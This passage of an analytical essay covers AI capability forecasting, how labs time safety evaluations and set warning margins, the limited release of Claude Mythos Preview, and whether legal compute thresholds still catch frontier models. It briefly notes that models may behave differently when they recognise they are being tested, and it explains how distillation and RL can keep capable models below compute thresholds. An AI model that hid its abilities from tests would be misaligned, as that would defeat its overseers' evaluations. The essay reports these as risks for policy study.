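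In October 2026, Stewart (2026) wrote in *The Epoch Brief* that the ECI's upward trend "continues unabated". A month later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, well above the previous record of 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that this score was above the pre-Astra trend. They said AI's own contributions to research might be speeding up progress, but cautioned that the score was "just one data point".

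Those five points equal a little over four months of progress at the recent rate. Astra had been out for at least a month, so the jump from one record to the next was at most about three months. That is still larger than any jump among the 13 models in the table.

The distance from the trend is harder to estimate because Epoch AI changed its method in the meantime. Its September trend line gives a score of 167.9 for Fable 5.2's release date, with a 90% range of about 164 to 174. The new method moved strong models' scores by about one point on average. After adjusting for this, Fable 5.2 was probably four to six months ahead of the trend, with a score at the edge of the range. One model in ten should fall outside a 90% range by chance, so this result alone doesn't prove a second break.

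Astra's score shows why mixing versions is risky. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reported 166, almost exactly on the September line. By November, Epoch AI had revised the score to 169, which would put Astra two to three months ahead of that line. The revision moved Astra further than the largest jump in the table.

In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry (2026) says the new method gives better-justified ranges and allows direct comparisons between models. Bogaart and colleagues report a 72% probability that Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. But the new scores depend on a small technical choice about how to handle benchmark scores of 100%, as Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. An S-shaped curve never reaches 100%, so a perfect score would imply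 infinite capability, and modelers have to replace it with a slightly lower number. Replacing it with 99% puts the model 4.6 units of $1/\alpha$ above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99.9% puts it 6.9 units above. The choice matters most for the strongest models, which have the most scores of 100% and are the ones forecasters care about.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that OpenAI's next model soon joined Fable 5.2 at the top of the index. Because models from two companies scored similarly, a measurement error in one model is a less likely explanation. Pretraining loss at OpenAI had also begun to fall faster in February, which is a plausible cause of faster progress.

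Detecting an acceleration from a handful of models is difficult. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* simulated progress that suddenly doubled in speed, and its method usually detected the change within two to three months. But when the simulated progress was steady, the method still reported an acceleration 38% of the time. If an acceleration and no acceleration had seemed equally likely beforehand, and the method always caught real ones, a detection would raise the probability of a real acceleration only to about 72%. A planner can reasonably respond to a detection by testing sooner, since waiting for certainty would use up the warning time.

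The overall score also hides differences between tasks. When Astra led the general index at 166, Lee put it at 170 for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. The gap between Astra's mathematics and software scores equals five months of progress at the general rate. Hong tested six models, including the top two on the index, on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

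METR found a similar gap after it added longer and more open-ended tasks in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also states in its title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Forecasters may therefore have no good way to confirm a trend they predicted correctly.

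### What forecasters expected

People's forecasts can be wrong in two ways. Bias is the average error, and spread is how much the errors vary around that average. They combine as

$$\text{mean squared error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{spread}^2.$$

If three forecasts are too low by 4, 5 and 6 points, the forecaster can remove most of the error next time by adding 5 points. If the errors are −6, 0 and +6, adding a fixed amount won't help. A new rate of progress mainly biases forecasts in one direction until forecasters notice it, while irregular progress spreads the errors out.

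After the move to reasoning models, forecasts based on the old trend would have been consistently too low. By late February 2025, the trend line for non-reasoning models was 8.3 points below the line for reasoning models. The typical scatter around the new line was 1.2 points, so this bias would have accounted for 98% of the squared error. By November 2026, the gap between the two lines would have grown to more than 21 points.

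A forecast based on a longer record would have done better. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* extended the trend up to the start of September 2024, just before the first reasoning models, and found that this forecast would have "slightly underestimated" the following year's progress. The researchers had deliberately picked the worst possible starting date. Their data included years before GPT-4, when the top score rose faster, and this partly made up for the forecast not including the later break in the trend.

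Large forecasting errors were common well before reasoning models. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasting contests on four benchmarks. For MATH, a set of competition problems, the forecasters expected a best score of about 13% by June 2022 and about 50% by 2025. Google's Minerva reached 50% in June 2022. The forecasts were also too low on MMLU, as described earlier, but too high on a test of how well image classifiers resist deliberate tampering.

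The largest error in this record came in the middle of the scaling regime, so it can't be blamed on the end of pretraining's dominance. More compute was only part of the reason for Minerva's gains. Google had also trained the model on a large body of mathematical text, had it write out its working, and took the most common of many answers. Forecasters who extrapolated from compute would have missed the gains from these methods too.

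Some people overestimated how fast AI would progress in 2025. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen good arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have brought METR's time horizon to eight hours by August. GPT-5 reached a little over two hours by METR's estimate at the time. Greenblatt concluded that horizons were doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024, and that much larger training runs had not produced "any very large jumps". The year was a fair test of the view that reinforcement learning would make progress jumpy, and progress was smoother than people who held that view had feared.

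In January 2026 the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model at the time, had a horizon of about five hours, so the forecast implied a doubling roughly every five months. Within weeks METR measured Opus 4.6 at around 12 hours, and Cotra wrote that the forecast had been much too conservative. Part of the error came from assuming that progress would slow down, since three doublings at the recent four-month pace would have given 40 hours by the end of the year.

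Forecasts that followed the new trend did better. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) predicted a horizon of 16 hours from the model's scores on other benchmarks, on the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and before METR had tested it. METR later estimated at least 16 hours. This forecast was easier than Cotra's because the model already existed and had published scores. An informal extrapolation from Anthropic's own index gave 87 hours, above the top of METR's range.

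A prediction market also did well over a longer period. Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* let people bet on ranges of scores.

| Highest ECI in 2026 | Odds early in the year | Later odds |
|---|---|---|
| Below 165 | 17% | 10% |
| 165–170 | 21% | 18% |
| 170–175 | 29% | 28% |
| 175–180 | 19% | 26% |
| Above 180 | 14% | 19% |

Manifold's early odds imply a median of about 172, two points above where Epoch AI's September trend line would end the year. Fable 5.2 scored 174, which is within the range bettors thought most likely. Bettors had therefore allowed for some acceleration beyond the trend, and a score that looked surprising next to the trend line was close to what they expected. Their later odds shifted toward higher scores. The market had only a few dozen participants, and a stronger model could still appear before the year ends.

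Accurate benchmark forecasts can still mislead people about practical work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons inferred from the ECI with OpenAI and Google data on what their models can do inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario, the ratios were above 110. Naam says the gap has been widening.

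Part of this gap arises because METR's original tasks have clear goals and mostly automatic marking, while a company's research is messier. The same model will therefore have a shorter horizon on that research, and the extrapolations may have been right about the benchmarks. But forecasting when AI will be able to run a research project also requires predicting how well benchmark results carry over to real work, and Naam's comparison suggests that forecasts have recently erred more on this than on the benchmarks.

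Forecasters have underestimated benchmark scores more often than they have overestimated them, both before and after 2024, while the best-known extrapolations about real work have been far too high. Errors on benchmarks did not clearly grow after the shift, and Manifold's bettors in 2026 did much better than Steinhardt's forecasters in 2021. But the evidence is thin, because the questions differed in subject, difficulty and length. A convincing comparison would need the same people to answer the same question every year, about a test that was still hard enough to measure the best models when the forecasts resolved.

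## How should companies time safety evaluations and set thresholds when jumps are possible?

AI companies can't wait for better forecasts before scheduling safety work. The leading ones schedule it through a frontier safety framework, a public document that names dangerous capabilities, commits the company to test for them, and sets out the safeguards a model needs once it reaches a certain level of ability, called a capability threshold. METR proposed such frameworks in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have since published one.

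Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one threshold at models that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. The safeguards for such a model include classifiers (programs that screen prompts and answers) and protection against theft of the model. These safeguards take time to build and check, so the company needs a warning before a model reaches the threshold. How early the warning must come depends on how fast and how evenly models improve.

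### The first testing schedules

The first frameworks tied testing to effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. Anthropic's policy of September 2023 required tests after every fourfold increase, and at least every three months. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for tests after every twofold increase or major algorithmic breakthrough. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 aimed for tests at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, the training that follows pretraining. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) announced "early warning evaluations" that would run often enough to give notice before a model became dangerous.

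With training compute growing fivefold a year and algorithms improving threefold, effective compute grows about 15-fold a year. At that pace, OpenAI's trigger would be met about every three months, Anthropic's every six and Google DeepMind's every eight. The three-month rules at Anthropic and Google DeepMind would therefore usually have required an evaluation first.

Anthropic also wanted a sixfold buffer in effective compute between the alarm level and the threshold. If a model fell just short of the alarm level at one test, the next test would come after at most fourfold growth, which leaves a factor of 1.5 before the threshold. If effective compute grew 15-fold a year, the company would have about eight weeks to finish its safeguards.

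These three triggers suited pretraining better than later training methods. When a developer raises RL compute from 1% to 100% of pretraining compute, total training compute grows only 1.98-fold, too little to set off any of them. The company could count the improvement from RL as an algorithmic gain, but it would first have to measure how much the model had improved, which is the purpose of the test.

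### What changed, and why

In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished its latest tests three days late, and it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. It said the shorter interval had led its teams to test often but less thoroughly. Some tests had lacked basic elicitation, meaning techniques that bring out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.

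Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer at the same time, because it couldn't estimate with any confidence how far a model was from a threshold. It considered the risk minimal while "capability improvements happen more smoothly with scale", but said it might need numerical predictions later. OpenAI had released its first reasoning models a month earlier, so Anthropic removed its explicit allowance for rapid progress just as the top models began to improve faster.

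Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic now argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow the industry recommendations alone. It still commits to delaying in some cases, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model.

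Until OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025, it had ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing "high risk" models with suitable safeguards, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI reasoned in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that safety would increasingly depend on real-world safeguards as models improved. It also decided to handle political manipulation through its terms of service. A year later, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets new legal requirements, included harmful manipulation among its risk tiers.

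Google DeepMind has revised its framework three times. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the September 2025 version emphasized applying safeguards before a model crosses a dangerous boundary. The April 2026 version added a new kind of capability level and a stricter security standard.

| Company | Thresholds in the latest framework found | When the company assesses models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Help with known chemical or biological weapons; help with novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Risk Report every 3–6 months, with extra analyses for some new models |
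| OpenAI (April 2025) | "High" and "Critical" levels for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | Before releasing a frontier model, and for internal agents that substantially advance the frontier |
| Google DeepMind (April 2026) | "Critical Capability Levels", with AI research and misalignment now in one domain | "Throughout the model lifecycle" |

Anthropic no longer uses a multiple of effective compute to time its evaluations. Each Risk Report covers the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. Between reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The 30 days start from that determination, so staff may have been using the model for much longer.

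All three companies have moved from numerical triggers toward judgement. This has an advantage, because a fixed multiple of compute would have missed the rise of reasoning models, but it also makes the companies' promises harder to check. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent review, welcomed the latest changes but criticized the framework's reliance on internal judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found OpenAI's new structure more sensible than the old one, but objected that it doesn't specify how sure the company must be that its safeguards work.

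### How wide should the warning margin be?

A company can calculate how far below the threshold to set its alarm. Suppose ability grows by $g$ points a year, tests are $d$ years apart, safeguards take $p$ years to prepare, and a jump may add $j$ points to the usual growth. In the worst case, a model falls just short of the alarm level at one test. Ability then rises by $gd$ before the next test and by another $gp$ while the company prepares its safeguards, and the jump can come at any time in between. The margin $M$ between the alarm and the threshold must therefore be at least

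$$M = g(d+p)+j.$$

The ECI has been rising by about 14 points a year. If tests are three months apart and safeguards take three months, $d$ and $p$ are both 0.25 years, and the company needs a 7-point margin if there are no jumps. Allowing for a 5-point jump raises the margin to 12 points, or about ten months of progress. A jump of that size is realistic, since o1-mini beat the previous record by 6.6 points and Claude Fable 5.2 beat the one before it by 5.

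Suppose the company has kept its margin at 7 points. A five-point jump leaves only 2 points for ordinary growth, so $d+p$ must shrink to 2/14 of a year, or about 52 days. If safeguards take three months, the company would finish them too late even if it tested every day.

| Time between tests | Time to prepare safeguards | Growth a year | Margin without a jump | Margin with a five-point jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
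| 1 month | 3 months | 14 points | 4.7 | 9.7 |
| 3 months | 3 months | 14 points | 7 | 12 |
| 6 months | 3 months | 14 points | 10.5 | 15.5 |
| 3 months | None, already built | 14 points | 3.5 | 8.5 |
| 3 months | 7.5 months | 14 points | 12.3 | 17.3 |
| 3 months | 3 months | 28 points | 14 | 19 |

Three months may be too little time to develop safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks, or ways around its safeguards, at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward program combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it reached the goal on 6 October, about seven and a half months later and ahead of its deadline. The company had initially described the goal as a research problem on which progress might be hard to predict. Other safeguards may take less time, but a plan that allows only three months for every safeguard is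 optimistic.

The bottom row shows that faster growth can matter more than a jump. Doubling the growth rate adds 7 points to the required margin, and the jump adds 5. A company that prepares for an occasional jump but assumes last year's growth rate could still finish its safeguards too late.

The margin also depends on how much risk the company accepts. Suppose five-point jumps come at random, once every two years on average. In the half year between a score just below the alarm threshold and the completion of safeguards, there is a 22% chance of at least one jump and a 2.6% chance of two or more. A margin of 12 points covers only one jump, so a company that considered 2.6% too high for a catastrophic danger would need 17 points to cover a second.

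A company can turn the margin into a test score with the S-shaped curve behind the ECI. Suppose a test has an $\alpha$ of 0.1 and a success rate of 50% marks the dangerous level. A margin of 7 ECI points puts the alarm at 33%, and a margin of 12 puts it at 23%. With the wider margin, the company would react to models that still fail more than three-quarters of the time.

### What the calculation leaves out

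A general index doesn't measure danger. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, was further ahead of trend on cyber benchmarks than on general capability. A company would need separate values of $g$ and $j$ for each dangerous ability, and the records for those abilities are shorter and noisier than the ECI's. It would also need to know where on the scale the danger begins. A 5-point error in that threshold would use up the whole allowance for a jump.

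Tests can also understate what a model can do, because better prompting or tools can improve its performance later without further training. If these could add another $u$ points after the test, the margin must be at least $g(d+p)+j+u$. With $u=3$, the 12-point margin becomes 15. When Anthropic asked 18 people about Mythos Preview, only one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, but four gave it a 50% chance of being able to do so after three months of work on its supporting software.

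A model may also behave differently if it recognizes that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists this among the limitations of its misalignment analysis, along with the possibility that relevant abilities change suddenly with scale. The first problem calls for a larger $u$ and the second for a larger $j$, but the company has little data for estimating either.

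### The release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's capability index is the best guide to what the company could have expected from Mythos Preview. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 153 in early February 2026 and Mythos Preview scored about 161 two months later, both read by eye from a chart. At the earlier pace of 15.7 points a year, the score would have risen 2.6 points in two months. Mythos Preview was therefore about 5.4 points above the extended trend, close to the value of $j$ used above.

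The cyber test results were more alarming. *Overview*, an independent summary of Anthropic's report on the model, reports that the model had a 100% success rate on Cybench, a set of hacking-competition problems. *Claude Mythos*, an independent commentary, warned that public access would give attackers previously unknown ways into nearly all important software, though the evidence for this was less clear.

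Anthropic decided against general release of the model because of the large increase in capabilities. It gave a limited set of partners, including Amazon Web Services, access to the model so they could find and fix software weaknesses before attackers could exploit them. *Claude Mythos* describes the model as the first since OpenAI's GPT-2 that a developer initially withheld from the public altogether.

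According to *Overview*, Anthropic made this decision because of cyber ability, and its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it. The current policy still has no threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic's tests revealed the danger and the company acted on it, but its thresholds had left out the ability that mattered most, a gap that better-timed tests would not have fixed.

The size of the jump also mattered less than the level of capability the model had reached. If that level was dangerous, a model that reached it exactly on trend would have needed the same restrictions.

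*Claude Mythos Preview*, from the same independent summary, dates Anthropic's internal use of an early version of the model to 24 February, six weeks before the announcement on 7 April. Keeping the model from the public did not address the risks of that internal use, such as theft or misaligned behavior.

In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, alongside a less restricted model, Mythos 5. *Behold Mythos!* explains that classifiers check each prompt to Fable 5 for requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and some other subjects. Depending on the settings, the model refuses a flagged request or passes it to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic acknowledged that these precautions were imperfect and could interfere with legitimate work.

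The limited release of Mythos Preview gave defenders about two months before a model of this class reached the public. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber benchmarks within weeks, so a company that holds back a model can delay the danger only until a rival releases something similar.

### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | How it helps | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
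| Testing at fixed dates | Shortens $d$ | Rushed tests | A new model that arrives between dates |
| Testing at each major training stage | Catches a jump during training | More tests, on unfinished models | Gains from later training or tools |
| Testing before internal use | Keeps staff from relying on an untested model | Delays research | Theft of a model that is still waiting |
| Wider margin | Allows for $j$ | Safeguards that come too early | A jump larger than expected |
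| Preparing safeguards early | Shortens $p$ | Work on dangers that may never arrive | A danger that needs different safeguards |
| Staged release | Limits who can misuse the model | Lost sales and unequal access | Internal risks and rivals' models |

Testing on fixed dates works when capabilities grow steadily, but a jump usually arrives with a new model, so it is better to test at each training stage. An early test can be falsely reassuring because later training could bring out a dangerous ability, just as it brought out the ability to solve hard mathematics problems. A company that tests after pretraining therefore has to test again after reinforcement learning.

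A company can manage without a margin if it tests every model before anyone uses it and is willing to wait. At worst, it discovers that a new model is already over the threshold and keeps it out of use for the three months it takes to prepare safeguards. A wider margin lets the company avoid that delay by starting to prepare earlier. A company that has no margin and won't wait will end up using a dangerous model without adequate safeguards.

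Waiting sets a company back when rivals carry on, delays its own research, and leaves time for the model to leak. Anthropic now reviews models before internal deployment, which addresses the weakness exposed by Mythos Preview's six weeks of internal use. For risks from research inside the company, testing before internal deployment matters more than testing just before public release, because the model can do most of its work before it is released.

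The downside of a wider margin is easier to estimate. If the company allows for a five-point jump that never comes, its safeguards are ready at least five points early, which is a little over four months at the current pace. Having classifiers that block help with biological weapons ready that early is a modest burden, but security measures that slow down every researcher are a much larger one, so a company might reasonably choose a wider margin for some dangers than for others.

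A margin is also useful only if tests are precise enough to show whether a model is within it. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to confidently rule out that a model had crossed the automated-research threshold it then used, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold but still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, because it had promised one for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This is a sensible way to handle an uncertain margin, since the company does the extra work without first having to determine whether a model has crossed the threshold.

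Early preparation helps most when the same safeguard works against many dangers. Better protection against theft is useful whichever dangerous ability comes first, whereas a classifier for biology does little against hackers. Since $p$ is often longer than the time between tests, shortening it will usually reduce the margin more than testing more often. In the table of margins, having the safeguards already built reduces the margin by 3.5 points, and moving from quarterly to monthly tests reduces it by 2.3.

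Companies could also slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes laws that would include speed limits against full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems keep improving their successors, along with testing, auditing, and evaluators embedded in companies. Slowing down reduces the growth rate, $g$, but growth would have to slow a great deal to replace the other remedies. With quarterly tests, three months of preparation and a margin of 7 points, it would have to fall from 14 points a year to 4 to leave room for a five-point jump, which is slower than the roughly 6 points a year of models without reasoning.

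### Thresholds crossed between tests

A strong argument for capability thresholds is that they don't depend on a forecast. A model that can help a novice build a weapon needs the same safeguards whether that ability arrived gradually or suddenly, and whether it came from pretraining or RL. A threshold based on a date or an amount of compute would become obsolete whenever the source of progress changed.

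A threshold has no effect until somebody notices that a model has crossed it. Anthropic's threshold for automated research, for example, could be met in two ways. A model could meet it by replacing all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The company could also meet it if it observed or expected progress at twice the rate it would see without significant help from AI, provided that automation was a plausible cause and the trend seemed likely to speed up further. Doubling the rate means making two years of ordinary progress in one year, which is a higher bar than doubling each researcher's output.

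Anthropic's August Risk Report covered its models as of 15 July and estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of two. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the July models had already crossed this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the unpublished figures. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned toward thinking that the July models had not crossed the threshold.

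No test of research progress can reliably distinguish 1.97 from 2. The measurement is also slow, because Anthropic has to compare current progress with its fastest earlier progress over at least three generations of models. By the time faster research shows up in benchmark scores, much of it is already finished. In documents for its planned share sale, Anthropic warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only afterwards. A week later, it added that this had happened to it before.

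On 10 November, 118 days after the date the August report covered, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself. Like a warning margin, the word "expect" in the policy lets the company act before the evidence is complete, but it also makes the threshold depend on a forecast, which capability thresholds were supposed to avoid.

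Outsiders can't check that forecast. Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but the published version leaves out most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic removed it, saying that the information could speed up other developers. That may be a good reason, but the public then has to trust the company's judgement on the question where a late decision would matter most.

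METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. Crossing an early-warning threshold unnoticed is much less serious than crossing the dangerous level, and a four-month interval is tolerable if the margin between the threshold and the dangerous level is wide enough. At 14 points a year, ordinary growth would raise scores by about 4.5 points in 118 days, which is within the 7-point margin. But AP (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. If its models' scores were also rising twice as fast, at 28 points a year, they would rise about 9 points over the same period and exceed the margin.

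Anthropic paused general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that its safeguards could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause protects the public from misuse of those models, but the automated-research threshold concerns models' use inside the company, where they can keep speeding up research. Anthropic had recognized this gap in October. *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company plans a separate policy on the pace of AI development because rules about releasing dangerous models may not be enough.

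## Do compute thresholds in law still pick out the most capable models?

AI companies' own capability thresholds depend on tests that the companies mostly run and interpret themselves. Lawmakers in the European Union (EU), California and New York wanted a trigger that left less to judgement, so they chose a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a developer has legal duties. The leading models almost certainly exceed all of these thresholds. But the EU's lower threshold now also covers models far behind the leaders, and some strong models fall below every threshold because newer methods can add a lot of ability without adding much to the compute that the laws count.

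### Why lawmakers chose compute

In its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, the European Commission (2025) uses training compute to identify general-purpose models because it combines model size and the amount of training data into one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. The Commission had decided that a precise list of the abilities that make a model general-purpose was not feasible. It called compute an "imperfect proxy" for capability but the most suitable one at present.

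Developers also know roughly how much compute a large training run will use before it starts, because they have to reserve the chips, whereas they can't test capabilities until there is a model. Large runs are also hard to hide. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, points out that regulators can track scarce chips and energy. While pretraining drove progress, regulators could also use scaling laws to predict roughly how capable the next model would be, and the rules affected only a few rich companies.

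### The rules

The AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". These providers must evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model falls into this class if it has "high impact capabilities", and the law presumes that it does if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The European Commission's *Recital 111* defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

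The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, but allows the provider to argue that the model is an exception to the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

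President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a US federal threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in October 2023, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which became law that September, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, counting any later fine-tuning or RL. Anyone who releases such a model must publish a basic transparency report. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

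California officials can't extend the law to a model below the threshold. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) records that lawmakers excluded such models to address objections to the bill. They also removed the Attorney General's power to change which developers the law covers through regulation, and replaced it with a yearly report of recommendations.

The original version of New York's RAISE Act combined 10<sup>26</sup> operations with compute costs above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* says this version also referred to distillation, or training a small model on a larger one's outputs. The amended law, which Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) dates to 27 March 2026, uses California's threshold instead.

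Illinois followed in July with a law for developers that have more than $500 million in revenue and use massive computing power, according to Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026) reports that the law also requires yearly independent audits, which California's lawmakers had dropped from SB 53.

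### What the count includes

| Source of improvement | EU count | California count |
|---|---|---|
| RL | Includes it, but not the training of separate reward models | Includes it |
| Generated training data | Includes the cost of generating private data, but not public data | Doesn't mention it |
| Distillation | Leaves out the larger model's training | Doesn't mention it |
| Longer answers after release | Leaves them out | Leaves them out |
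| Better training methods | Leaves out the research that found them | Doesn't mention it |

RL adds to the count only through the compute it uses, which can be small compared with its effect on capability. If a developer uses 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for pretraining and raises RL from 1% to 100% of pretraining compute, the total only reaches 8 × 10<sup>25</sup>, still below California's threshold. A hundredfold increase in RL compute doubled o1's score on a math competition.

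The EU counts the compute used to generate private training data toward its threshold, including compute for samples the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Compute used to generate data that anyone can download is excluded, because a developer may be unable to distinguish that data from other public text.

Distillation can still keep a capable model well below the threshold. Suppose a company has a model with a trillion parameters that took 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train. The company uses it to write a trillion tokens of worked solutions, then trains a model with 20 billion parameters on the best tenth. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and generating text takes about two.

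| Step | Compute (FLOP) | Does it count in the EU? |
|---|---|---|
| Training the large model | 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> | No |
| Generating a trillion tokens with it | 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | Yes, if the data are private |
| Pretraining the small model on 10 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | Yes |
| Training it on the best 100 billion generated tokens | 1.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> | Yes |

The small model's count is 3.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, about a third of the EU threshold. Here the same company developed both models and already has duties for the large one. The gap matters more when a different company develops the small model by copying the large model's answers.

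A company can also add RL to someone else's model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says a company that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The RL behind the first reasoning models probably used far less, so a company could train a downloadable model to reason at length and stay well below that limit.

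Compute thresholds don't count any of the inference compute a model uses after deployment. Two models with 200 billion parameters, both trained on 40 trillion tokens, would therefore count about the same even if one gives short answers and the other reasons at length. The scores assume that both models follow OpenAI's inference curve for o1.

| | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 4.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |
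| Tokens per answer | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Compute per answer | 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP | 4 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP |
| Math competition score | 20% | 80% |
| Above the EU threshold? | Yes | Yes |
| Above California's threshold? | No | No |

Both models are above the EU's threshold, so the EU does little harm by treating them alike. Their providers have to assess risks throughout each model's life, and a competent assessment would include long answers. California covers neither model, however much better the second one becomes. Leaving inference out of the count therefore matters most for models below the threshold.

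### Two critics

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024), written before reasoning models arrived, argued that compute predicts risk poorly. Better data, better training methods and more inference compute all improve a model without adding much to its training compute. Researchers also have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at a given scale, so nobody can know where to set the threshold. Hooker found that no government had justified choosing 10<sup>25</sup> or 10<sup>26</sup> over another number, and that no model then in use had reached the American threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>.

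Hooker shows that small models often beat much larger ones. Aya 23, for example, outperformed BLOOM with 4.5% of its parameters. This is weaker evidence against compute thresholds than it looks, because the laws count operations, not parameters, and a small model can win partly because it used more compute. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, more than a 176-billion-parameter model trained on 400 billion tokens.

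Hooker also warned that vague rules for counting operations would leave loopholes. The Commission's guidelines closed several of these a year later, for example by including discarded samples and by counting every operation equally, regardless of its numerical precision.

Caputo argued in early 2025 that frontier AI laws are based on the assumption that pretraining will keep producing large gains. If those gains stopped, the leading companies would stall at what Caputo calls the "pretraining frontier", the most that pretraining alone can achieve. Demand for chips would ease, more companies would catch up, and each would look for its own way to make further progress. Regulators would then have to watch many developers using methods whose results are harder to predict.

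Caputo considers several replacements for a threshold based on pretraining:

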